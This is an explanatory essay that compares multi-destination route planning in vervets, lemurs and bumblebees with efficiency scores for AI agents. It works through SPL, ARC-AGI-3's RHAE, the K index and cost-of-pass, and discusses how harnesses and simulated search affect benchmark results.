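An influential claim that monkeys plan several steps ahead came from an experiment with four sites arranged in a diamond. Gallistel and Cramer describe captive vervet monkeys that sometimes returned to the starting point, where an experimenter had put a grape after they left. The monkeys took the shortest round trip, around the diamond, on 20 of the 26 trials on which they returned, and the shortest one-way route, a zigzag, on five of the seven on which they didn't. The two routes separate after the first site the monkey reaches, so the best choice there depends on where the trip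 will end. Gallistel and Cramer concluded that the monkeys thought at least three destinations ahead.

The primatologist Charles Janson later disputed this. Howard and Fragaszy report that he found that whether the monkeys returned did not depend on whether food was waiting at the start. The zigzags may therefore have been poor attempts at a four-site problem rather than good solutions to a three-site one. He also found that the routes in this study and two other primate studies were longer on average than nearest-neighbour routes.

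Howard and Fragaszy ran their own test, in which capuchin monkeys used a joystick to move a laser dot to three pieces of food. The monkeys preferred the piece nearest the dot and showed no sign of looking further ahead. But there were only two monkeys, and moving a laser dot is very different from foraging.

*Vervet monkeys use paths consistent with context-specific spatial movement heuristics* (Teichroeb, 2015) studied this question in wild vervets in Uganda. Six wooden platforms stood in a clearing, each with a slice of banana. In 276 trials, a lone monkey visited every platform exactly once. The monkey took the shortest route in 110 of these trials (40%), and in 107 of those 110, the route also followed the convex hull.

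Teichroeb gives several reasons to think that the monkeys were using a rule. The monkeys that found the shortest route did so after 2.2 runs on average, and routes did not get shorter with experience. From platform 5, where most trials began, two routes tied for the shortest at 26.6 metres, but only one followed the hull. The monkeys took that route 85 times and the other route three times. A monkey that cared only about total distance would have had no reason to prefer either.

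However, the popular route also began with the nearest platform, so the monkeys may have wanted their first piece of banana sooner. Two adult males provided 254 of the 276 trials. Teichroeb concedes that the monkeys could have been calculating the shortest routes, which happened to resemble the hull.

### Learning a circuit by repetition

An animal can find the shortest route without planning it, even on a layout where the nearest-neighbour rule produces a longer one. In *Bees do not use nearest-neighbour rules for optimization of multi-location routes*, Lihoreau, Chittka and colleagues (2011) arranged six artificial flowers in a flight room so that the shortest circuit from the nest and back was 24.6 metres and the nearest-neighbour circuit was 33.8 metres. Eight bumblebees each made 80 foraging trips. They used the shortest circuit on 21% of trips and the nearest-neighbour circuit on 0.3%.

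The bees' improvement over successive trips suggests that they did not plan their route, although those averages alone look like evidence of planning. The bees first used the shortest circuit after about 27 trips on average. They flew about 65 metres per trip over the first ten trips and 38 metres per trip over the last ten. Lihoreau and colleagues suggest that the bees improved by trial and error, perhaps by comparing the length of each circuit with the lengths of earlier ones.

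*A Simple Iterative Model Accurately Captures Complex Trapline Formation by Bumblebees* (Reynolds, Lihoreau and Chittka, 2013) turned this idea into a model. A simulated bee chooses each flight at random but favours nearby flowers, with probabilities inversely proportional to the square of the distance. When it completes a circuit of all the flowers that is no longer than its shortest so far, the model multiplies the probability of each flight in that circuit by a fixed factor, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

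For example, suppose a bee can fly from one flower to another that is 1 metre away or to one 2 metres away. The squares of the distances are 1 and 4, so it chooses the nearer flower 80% of the time and the farther one 20%. Now suppose that flying to the farther flower makes the whole circuit shorter, and that each success doubles the odds of choosing it again. The probability of choosing it then rises from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and 80%. After four successes, the bee has reversed its original preference without using a map or predicting anything.

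With ten or fewer randomly placed flowers, the model's circuits were on average less than 1.25 times the shortest possible length. Reynolds and colleagues give 1.25 as the figure for the nearest-neighbour rule. Learning works better in some settings than in others, though. *Continuous Radar Tracking Illustrates the Development of Multi-destination Routes of Bumblebees* reports that, with experience, radar-tracked bees visited feeders in an order closer to the best possible one. But their routes, measured in straight lines between feeders, did not get shorter, and only one bee ever used the shortest route. In an earlier experiment with feeders in a regular pentagon, every bee used the shortest route.

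To separate gradual learning from planning or a ready-made heuristic, researchers need to look at an animal's first attempts. *Mild movement sequence repetition in five primate species* (Kumpan, Vining and colleagues, 2022) compared 852 trials by vervets, Japanese macaques and three species of lemur with simulated agents that learned much as the model bees did. The vervets and macaques took efficient routes from the start and did not clearly improve. On a pentagon, vervets often found the shortest route on their first trial, while the simulated learners needed 70 to 100 trials.

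The lemurs began with longer routes and improved, with the fat-tailed dwarf lemurs improving most clearly. The contrast with the monkeys may not be due to species, because all the lemurs lived in captivity and all the monkeys ranged freely. An efficient first attempt on a pentagon also does not show planning, because the nearest-neighbour rule and the convex hull both give the shortest route there.

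### A layout on which simple rules fail

The strongest test of planning in these studies used the same group of wild vervets as Teichroeb's earlier experiment. In *Vervet monkey (Chlorocebus pygerythrus) behavior in a multi-destination route*, Teichroeb and Smeltzer (2018) arranged six platforms in a Z. Platforms 1 and 6 were the tips, and platforms 2 to 5 formed the diagonal, with 2 and 5 at the corners. From every starting platform, the shortest route differed from the nearest-neighbour route.

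From platform 1, at one tip, platform 3 was 3.9 metres away and platform 2, at a corner, was 4.0 metres away. A monkey following the nearest-neighbour rule would therefore go to platform 3, down the diagonal, out to the far tip and back to platform 2, travelling 21.5 metres. Visiting the platforms in order from 1 to 6 takes only 16.9 metres. The table groups the 615 trials in which a monkey on its own visited every platform once.

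| Starting platform | Trials | Shortest route | Nearest-neighbour route | Took the shortest | Took the nearest-neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip (1 or 6) | 230 | 16.9 m | 21.5 m | 39% | 41% |
| Corner (2 or 5) | 319 | 17.5 m | 21.9 m | 20% | 66% |
| Middle (3 or 4) | 66 | 19.9 m | 21.6 m | 11% | 50% |
| All | 615 | | | 26% | 55% |

Only one of the 120 possible orders from any starting platform is the shortest, so a monkey choosing at random would take it less than 1% of the time. The vervets took it 26% of the time, which makes them look like excellent planners only if the comparison is with a random null model. They followed the nearest-neighbour route twice as often, even though it was up to 27% longer. On a pentagon with sites five metres apart, the same group had taken the shortest route 91% of the time, so their efficiency depended heavily on whether a simple rule happened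 to work. Kumpan and colleagues note that Japanese macaques on an identical Z also relied on heuristics that did not give the shortest route.

The vervets may also have used another simple rule. When they started at a corner, they went straight along the diagonal about two-thirds of the time, leaving a tip behind. People also tend to choose routes that begin with a long straight stretch. Teichroeb and Smeltzer suggest that vervets may take a straight route if there is one and otherwise go to the nearest site, but results from the Z could not distinguish this rule from the nearest-neighbour rule.

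Teichroeb and Smeltzer nevertheless argue that most of the monkeys can plan but do so only when heuristics become too inefficient. They point out that the monkeys took the shortest route more often, relative to the nearest-neighbour route, from starting platforms where it saved more distance. But the saving doesn't explain the results well, because the monkeys took the shortest route about twice as often from the tips as from the corners, even though it saved almost the same distance (4.6 metres from the tips and 4.4 metres from the corners).

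A more likely explanation, which Teichroeb and Smeltzer also suspect, is that the monkeys couldn't tell 3.9 metres from 4.0. A monkey at tip 1 might go to platform 2 because it looks just as close as platform 3. If it then follows the nearest-neighbour rule, it will visit platforms 3, 4, 5 and 6 in order, which completes the shortest route. A monkey that never looked beyond the next platform would therefore take the shortest route from a tip about half the time. This makes the 90 shortest routes from the tips weak evidence of planning, and they are more than half of the 160 shortest routes the monkeys took in total.

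The best evidence comes from two of the 17 monkeys, which took the shortest route more often than any other kind. VP, a male, took it in 55% of his trials, but his routes from both tips became shorter with experience, which suggests he partly learned them by trial and error. GR, a female, took it in about 42% of her trials. She used it from early on and did not improve. When she started at a corner, she was also the best at fetching the food from the nearby tip before moving along the diagonal, although the tip was not the closest platform.

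GR behaved as expected of an animal that had considered the whole layout before moving. But she completed only 31 trials, and she would have made the same choice at the corners if she had followed a rule of collecting any outlying food before moving on.

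## How are efficiency scores for AI agents calculated?

The vervets' routes on the Z looked excellent compared with a random order and poor compared with the shortest route. Efficiency scores for AI agents depend just as much on the baseline, which may be the best possible performance, a person's performance or a random agent's performance. Another kind of score uses no baseline and gives the price of a correct answer.

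### Compared with the best possible performance

The standard score for robots that find their way around buildings resembles the linearity index that field researchers used for baboons. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed it so that different teams could compare their results. They called it Success weighted by Path Length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ/max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

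N is the number of test runs, and Σ means adding up their results. For run i, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. Unlike the straight line in the linearity index, the shortest route goes around walls. An agent only has to stop near the goal, so its route can be slightly shorter than ℓᵢ. Dividing by the larger of the two lengths keeps the score from exceeding 1.

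An agent that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary has an SPL of 0.5. So does an agent that fails half the time but otherwise takes the shortest route. Because the two get the same score, Anderson and colleagues recommend reporting other measures as well, such as energy use and collisions.

They also require the agent to signal that it has finished. Otherwise, an agent wandering at random would succeed whenever it happened to pass the goal. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still treats SPL as a key measure, and also describes a companion measure that counts these passes as successes. An agent that scores much higher on the companion measure than on the ordinary success rate has trouble knowing when to stop.

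SPL counts only distance. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes that a robot can turn on the spot without lowering its score, and *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the shortest route may be slower or use more energy than a longer one with gentler turns. SPL also penalises the same detour more on a short route. Two extra metres reduce the score to 0.5 on a 2-metre route but only to 0.91 on a 20-metre one, so *ObjectNav Revisited* warns against comparing scores between sets of routes with very different lengths.

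A bigger problem is that only an agent that already knows the way can be expected to take the shortest route. On the lock with 1,000 codes, the shortest route is a single try. The agent that has deduced two digits is equally likely to succeed on any try from the first to the tenth, so its average SPL is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/10, or about 0.29. No agent with the same information could average higher. For the same reason, Anderson and colleagues consider 0.5 a good score in a complex building the agent has never seen, and suggest testing people to find out what is achievable.

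A fairer baseline is the fewest steps an agent would need if it didn't know the answer at the start. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, use this baseline for tasks in which a language model has to work out a hidden rule. For example, the model may send text to an unknown cipher and receive the encrypted version. Their exploration efficiency ratio is

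η = T*/T_used × 1[success]

Here T* is the smallest number of queries that would identify the rule, and T_used is the number the agent made. The last term is 1 if the agent then answers every test question correctly and 0 otherwise. For a cipher that replaces each letter with a fixed other letter, T* is 1, because a single query containing the whole alphabet reveals every replacement. An agent that cracked it in ten queries would score 0.1.

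For harder rules, Yin and colleagues estimate T* by dividing the information needed to identify the rule by the information in each answer. They calculate that a circuit with four inputs and eight logic gates could be built in about 10¹² ways. Identifying one takes about 40 bits of information, or 40 yes-or-no answers. Each query reveals the output of all eight gates, or eight bits, so the agent needs at least 40/8 = 5 queries. It may need more, because there may be no five queries whose answers distinguish every possible circuit.

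T* is often known only as a range. On one circuit, T* was between 6 and 9 and people needed about 7 queries, so their ratio could be anywhere from 0.86 to 1.29. A ratio above 1 would mean they used fewer queries than the supposed minimum.

The number of queries used can be misleading too. In Yin and colleagues' main experiments, models explored for a fixed 10 or 20 turns before the test questions began. A model that worked out the cipher on its first query would still have used all 10 turns in the shorter setting, so the ratio would be 0.1 rather than 1. To measure efficiency accurately, testers would have to let the model signal when it was ready for the questions, as SPL does.

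### Compared with people

Testers don't have to calculate a human baseline, because they can watch people do the task. ARC Prize did this for the 135 turn-based games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Players see a grid of coloured cells and have to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), was inspired by SPL but replaces the shortest route with a person's action count. For each level the agent completes, the paper gives the formula

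S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the agent took. If a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 20, the agent scores (10/20)² = 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Only moves in the game count, so thinking is free. ARC Prize squares the ratio because an agent that used twice as many actions as a person would otherwise get half marks, which it considers too generous.

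Each game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The first level counts least because it is a tutorial that even a random agent may occasionally complete. For a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, the score is

E = min[(1 + 2 + … + k)/(1 + 2 + … + n), (1×S₁ + 2×S₂ + … + n×Sₙ)/(1 + 2 + … + n)]

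where Sₙ is the score on level n, and a level the agent didn't complete scores zero. The first term is a cap. An agent that completes four levels out of five cannot score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays them. The total score is the average over all games.

Credit for each level is also capped, so that an agent that finds a two-action exploit in a 20-action level doesn't earn enough to distort its score for the game. The paper's equation caps the ratio h/a at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a level score of up to 1.3225, but its text and ARC Prize's documentation cap the level score itself at 1.15.

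The difference can matter. Suppose an agent needs far fewer actions than the human baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game but 1.5 times as many on the fifth, where it scores 0.44.

| Highest possible level score | Game score |
|---|---|
| 1.00 (original rule) | 81.5% |
| 1.15 (text and documentation) | 91.5% |
| 1.3225 (equation) | 100% |

To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human baseline on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because an agent that finished at that point would earn (1/5)² = 4% of the credit for the level. But levels unlock in order, so the stopped agent also cannot play the later ones. In a five-level game, an agent that needed six times the baseline on level 1 and then matched it on the other four would score about 94% without the cutoff and zero with it.

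The human baseline has changed since launch. It was originally the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. On 14 April, ARC Prize changed it to the median player and raised the level cap from 1.00 to 1.15, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the lowest action count out of reach. The old level cap also meant that a player who beat the baseline on every level but one scored less than 100%. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

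The baseline is the upper median of the action counts of people who completed the level, which is the third-lowest count if four or five people finish. People who gave up are excluded, so the baseline can represent a better player than the typical participant. In one public game, only two of 14 people completed the last level, and the baseline is the higher of their two action counts. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

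In *momom2's Shortform*, forum commenter momom2 objects that the human baseline is noisy, that squaring penalizes agents below human level for no good reason, and that the caps leave little room to measure performance above that level. The commenter thinks this makes RHAE almost a yes-or-no test of whether an agent matches people, which overstates the problem, since an agent that needs 25% more actions than the baseline still scores 64%. The noise is more serious, because each baseline comes from only a handful of people. The caps also matter more now that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

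A human baseline also reflects what people already know. ARC Prize's games leave out letters, numbers, familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go", but they still rely on basic ideas about objects, space, gravity and creatures with goals, which people have used all their lives. An agent that needs more actions than a person may therefore lack some of this knowledge rather than the ability to plan.

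The participants received about $130 per session and another $5 for each game they solved, but nothing extra for using fewer actions. The baseline may therefore underestimate how efficient people can be when they try to be.

### Compared with chance

A random agent has no background knowledge and is easy to simulate, at least in software. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, use random search as a common baseline for organisms as different as single cells and people. Their score is

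K = log₁₀(τ_blind/τ_agent)

where τ_blind is the average cost of reaching the goal by random search and τ_agent is the agent's average cost. The cost can be time, energy or a number of actions. A K of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, 1 means it is ten times as efficient, and 2 means it is 100 times as efficient. On the lock, a random agent that may repeat codes needs 1,000 tries on average. The methodical agent needs 500.5, so its K is 0.30, while the agent with the clue needs 5.5, so its K is 2.26.

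Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K is only as good as its null model, and that the random agent must face the same costs and constraints as the real one. Suppose the lock had nine extra buttons that do nothing, and every agent except the random one knew to ignore them. If the random agent pressed one of them nine times out of ten, it would need ten times as many actions, and every other agent's K would rise by 1 even though none had improved.

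Their first biological example is an amoeba that follows a chemical signal to food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. They estimate that the trip takes about 100 seconds. For a cell wandering at random, they estimate the time as L²/D, where L is the distance and D, the rate at which randomly moving cells spread out, is 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. This gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30. Another common version of the formula halves the random cell's time and lowers K to between 1.88 and 2.00.

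The figure for the amoeba's own travel time may be too low. Elsewhere in the paper, Chis-Ciure and Levin state that the cell extends a protrusion of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. If the cell advances one protrusion at a time, the trip takes about 500 seconds, and K falls to about 1.5 or 1.6.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's second example is a flatworm whose head degenerates in a solution of barium chloride. Within 37 days, the worm grows a new head that tolerates the chemical, and the activity of about 2,700 genes changes. They suppose that tolerance requires one particular combination of ten of these genes, out of 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all. The worm takes 3.2 million seconds, so K is about 21.

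Chis-Ciure and Levin call this a minimum, because real gene regulation involves many more possibilities than their calculation allows. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions about how many genes are needed and how many combinations work. If three genes were enough, the same calculation would give a K of about 3. If ten were necessary but one combination in a million worked, K would be about 15. The worm might also have inherited a general response to this kind of stress instead of searching for one. K would be just as high in that case, because the calculation includes how long the worm took but not whether it searched.

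### The price of a correct answer

People who pay for AI agents may care more about the price of a correct answer than about how an agent compares with a person or a random search. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, calculate it as

v = C/R

where C is the average cost of an attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, an agent needs 1/R of them on average to get one right. The ten-cent solver from the earlier programming example, which succeeds 10% of the time, therefore costs $1.00 per correct answer, and the $1.50 agent, which succeeds 60% of the time, costs $2.50. If R is zero, the cost is infinite.

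*Efficient Agents* (2025), by a team at the technology company OPPO, applies this measure to GAIA, a set of questions that usually take several steps to answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 62% of them correctly, at $3.54 per correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 53%, at $0.98. The paper also lists an average cost of $0.705 per attempt for GPT-4.1, which would give $1.32 per correct answer instead of $0.98. GPT-4.1 is much cheaper than Claude 3.7 Sonnet by either figure.

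Qwen3-30B-A3B had the lowest cost per correct answer, $0.13, but it answered only 18% of the questions correctly and none of the hardest ones, for which its cost per correct answer is infinite. An average over easy and hard questions can therefore make a weak model look cost-effective, even if it would never answer the hard ones correctly in any number of attempts.

Erol and colleagues avoid infinite costs by including a human expert as a fallback and assuming the expert is almost always right. With this fallback, problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, cost $15.33 on average with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini. But if a provider halves its prices, an agent becomes twice as efficient by this measure without behaving any differently.

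### One run scored in five ways

Suppose the shortest solution to a task takes 10 actions, the human baseline is 16, an agent takes 20, and a random agent takes 2,000 on average. Each action costs one cent and, for RHAE, the task is a game with a single level. The table shows scores for the agent's run and for runs that match each baseline.

| Run | Actions | SPL | RHAE | K | Cost-of-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
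| Shortest | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.30 | $0.10 |
| Human | 16 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 2.10 | $0.16 |
| Agent | 20 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 2.00 | $0.20 |
| Random | 2,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | $20.00 |

The agent's exploration efficiency ratio depends on T*, the fewest actions an agent could need without knowing the task in advance. If T* is 10, the ratio is 0.5, the same as the agent's SPL. If learning the rules takes at least four more actions, T* is 14 and the ratio is 0.7. The random agent's RHAE is zero because the five-fold cutoff stops it after 80 actions.

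These scores can rank two successful agents in opposite orders over several tasks, but not on a single task, where using fewer actions never makes any score worse. Suppose another agent solves two such tasks, one in 10 actions and the other in 60, while the original agent takes 20 on each. The other agent has the higher average SPL (0.58 against 0.50), but the original agent has the higher RHAE (0.64 against 0.54) and the higher average K (2.00 against 1.91).

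The scores differ even more when the agent sometimes fails, for example if it reaches the goal in 20 actions half the time and gives up after 20 actions the other half.

| Score | Always succeeds | Fails half the time |
|---|---|---|
| SPL | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Exploration efficiency ratio (T* = 10) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| RHAE | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Cost-of-pass | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| K, if the agent tries again until it succeeds | 2.00 | 1.70 |
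| K, if each failure counts as 2,000 actions | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| K, if failures are left out | 2.00 | 2.00 |

SPL, the exploration efficiency ratio and RHAE score a failed run as zero, so they need no extra rule for failures. However, their scores don't reflect how much a failed run cost. If the failed runs lasted 100 actions instead of 20, SPL would still be 0.25, but the cost-of-pass would rise from $0.40 to $1.20.

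K does need an extra rule, because it uses the average cost of reaching the goal, which has no finite value if the agent sometimes never gets there. The last three rows show that the choice of rule can make the same agent look 100 times as efficient as chance or only twice as efficient.

### Why the scores don't reveal the method

These formulas use only whether the agent succeeded, the resources it used and, except for cost-of-pass, a baseline. Two agents with the same totals get the same score, however they chose their actions. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a program that scores 100% on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying moves that people made. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the same score on the same games for Tycho, a system that can build a working model of a game, test it and use it to plan. ARC Prize uses private games for its official scores,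 partly because moves can be replayed on public ones.

Private games prevent replay, but a simple heuristic may still happen to work well on a level, as it does with some layouts of fruit trees. Using a more demanding null model can show how much of a score such a heuristic could explain. In the worked example, the agent needs 20 actions and the random agent needs 2,000, so K is log₁₀(2,000/20), or 2. If a simple heuristic needs 25 actions and replaces the random agent as the null model, K falls to log₁₀(25/20), or about 0.1.

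## Do action counts in unfamiliar games separate planning from brute force?

ARC Prize counts actions in its ARC-AGI-3 games partly to expose brute force. The best AI score rose from under 1% in March 2026 to 100% in November, which has seriously tested whether action counts can do that.

On each turn, the player either presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell in a 64-by-64 grid. Nothing changes until the player acts. Players get no instructions, not even about what the keys do. The levels of each game build on one another. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of a game called ls20, in which the player carries a symbol through a map to a goal. On level 2, the player must rotate the symbol on the way and refuel at stations that work only once. On level 3, another object changes the symbol's colour. By level 5, the object that rotates the symbol is moving,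 and the player must time contact with it before running out of energy.

ARC Prize required every game to differ from the others so that solutions wouldn't carry over. As a practical check, it considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions.

The total includes the actions a player takes to learn the rules, so an agent that learns them slowly and then takes the shortest route can have the same total as one that learns them quickly and then blunders.

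### Ruling out random play

ARC Prize described the leading entries in the contest that accompanied its 2025 preview as "smart random". At that time, brute force could still beat some of the games.

| Entry | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Fluxonian | Language model | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
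| Explore It Till You Solve It | Maps the screens it has seen | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |

The efficiency score partly worked here, since Fluxonian scored more than twice as much as an entry that completed more than twice as many levels. But StochasticGoose still won, even though in one game it made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing before it learned which parts of the screen respond. This was trial and error rather than brute force, because the agent used what it learned from earlier clicks.

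ARC Prize made the full set of games much harder to win by random play. It ran a random player for up to 50,000 steps to catch levels that could be won by accident, then for 1,000,000 steps, during which every level after the first had to remain unbeaten. Even a million steps can miss levels that random play sometimes wins. If each attempt at a level lasts 100 steps, the run contains 10,000 attempts, and a level that random play wins once in 10,000 attempts on average would still have a 37% chance of remaining unbeaten.

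ARC Prize also directly estimated a random player's chance of winning each level. A program mapped the level by trying every action from every state it reached, merging routes that led to the same state. Even an incomplete map can be used to calculate bounds on the chance of a random win. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum acceptable chance as one in 10,000. The first level of the game ls20 exceeds this, at one in 355, but first levels are meant to be easy.

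These checks rule out only a player that learns nothing. On any level small enough to map completely, the mapping program would find a solution by exploring methodically, without understanding the game. The action limit stops an agent from doing the same during a test. If a level has 2,000 states and the human baseline is 30 actions, ARC Prize's five-fold cutoff ends the attempt after 150 actions.

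### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the four leading models that ARC Prize tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. By late July, Anthropic's newest model had reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the software that gives a model memory, tools and access to a task.

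ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The alternative, ARC Prize's Provider Adapter, uses features from the model's developer to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it grows too long. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-harness scores that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports for the newest models.

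| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

If the harness discards an agent's reasoning after every move, the agent may have to test the same rule again, which adds to its action count. A low score can therefore come from poor memory as well as poor planning. OpenAI made this complaint in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official harness. The Decoder explains that this harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. No leading model had got past the first level of one game on that harness, but OpenAI says Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was kept and its history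 condensed.

ARC Prize had reason to keep harnesses out of its official scores. In an early test, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Researchers had built that harness around a few of the public games, so its scores partly reflected their own ingenuity. Keeping a model's reasoning is a much more general kind of help, and ARC Prize now reports both results. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its AVO system, a harness that does more than keep reasoning, raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

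Much smaller systems have improved too. In ARC Prize's contest for open-source agents that work without an internet connection, the first milestone winner scored 1.21% in June. Faisal reports that the December winner scored 72.56%.

Part of the rise may come from practice. ARC Prize believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on many puzzles resembling its two earlier benchmarks. It designed the private ARC-AGI-3 games to be unlike the public ones so that this would be harder, but a model that has played thousands of similar games could still start with good heuristics for exploring a new one.

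### What the organisers had expected

At maximum reasoning effort on the provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the human baseline. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that people would still be more efficient than AI in their use of actions, and that even an AI that could solve a game might need substantially more exploration than a person.

ARC Prize now says its expectation was right only for brute-force systems, which still waste actions. Leading models show a more "binary-like" pattern, in which they generally play a game about as efficiently as people do once they have worked out its rules.

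Counting a leading model's actions may add little to knowing which games it finished. Results from Zeng and colleagues fit this. Claude Fable 5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, won 14 of the 25 public games (56%) and scored 58.7% for action efficiency. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's equivalent, won 15 (60%) and scored 62.3%. The efficiency scores are close to the win rates partly by luck, since unfinished games also earn some credit.

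The cutoff may exaggerate the pattern, because the official results exclude very slow successes. But an agent that needs two or three times as many actions as people would still finish well within the cutoff, and the cutoff cannot explain why Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

Astra's lead over people is harder to interpret. The participants earned nothing extra for using fewer actions, and half of the successful attempts took about eight minutes or less. Clicking is easier for people than careful thought, so some participants probably tried moves they could have worked out in their heads, as the Tetris players did when they rotated shapes on the screen. Astra's lower action count may partly reflect a different balance between thinking and acting.

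### Searching where moves are free

A low action count doesn't rule out brute force, mainly because the count excludes thinking and tool use. An agent can write a simulation of the game, try thousands of moves in it, and then play only the sequence that worked.

ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to solve the maze. It then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

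The Schema harness, built by Zeng and colleagues, makes this the agent's normal way of working. The language model writes a program that predicts how the game will respond to each action. Schema replays every past move through the program and reports any wrong predictions so that the model can correct the rules. The agent then searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal or a situation that would test an uncertain rule. Schema carries out the sequence in the real game, one action at a time, and stops as soon as a result differs from the program's prediction. With Schema, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games, compared with 58.7% in Claude Code.

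One of Schema's search methods is breadth-first search, which checks every position the player can reach in one move, then every position reachable in two, and so on. Suppose a level has four possible moves per turn and takes at least ten moves to solve. There are about 1.4 million sequences of up to ten moves (4 + 16 + … + 4¹⁰). A program that skips positions it has already reached will check far fewer, but it may still have to examine nearly every position on the board. The agent then makes ten moves in the real game. Another agent that saw the solution at once would also make ten, so the two would get the same score if they had used the same number of actions to learn the rules.

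By most definitions, including the one in Sutton and Barto's textbook, searching inside a model of the game is planning. That search can still be brute force, like trying a lock's codes in order. An action count can only show that the agent didn't use brute force in the game itself.

A low action count is still some evidence of learning. Searching in a simulation helps only if the simulation is right, because a route that works under the wrong rules will usually fail in the real game. An agent that solves an unfamiliar level in few actions has either learned enough of the rules from few observations or been lucky. ARC Prize defends the measure on similar grounds, as a count of how much experience with the game an agent needed.

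Searching in a copy also gets around limits on attempts, such as a cash machine keeping a card after three wrong codes. For example, someone who has stolen a website's file of scrambled passwords can test any number of guesses on another computer without locking the account.

### What the costs reveal

Costs give some idea of how much thinking Astra did to choose its moves. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it reasons before replying.

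| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider's harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the provider's harness, more reasoning made the runs steadily cheaper, probably because every move requires another call to the model, so thinking longer saves money if it leads to fewer moves. That would fit an agent that plans, but the costs alone aren't enough to confirm it, because a model could also save money by writing shorter replies or condensing its history more often.

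The top row is the best evidence against a huge search hidden in Astra's reasoning. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7%, and a model that reasons so little is unlikely to be checking thousands of sequences. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this beats maximum effort on the standard harness by 34 points. However, some of the reasoning may have moved into the visible replies. That might also explain why Astra did better with effort set to none than to low on the standard harness, where the model can carry forward only its notes.

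Astra used about half as many actions as people but cost roughly 26 times as much per game. The 99.9% run averaged about $342 per game across the 55 games in the private set, while ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

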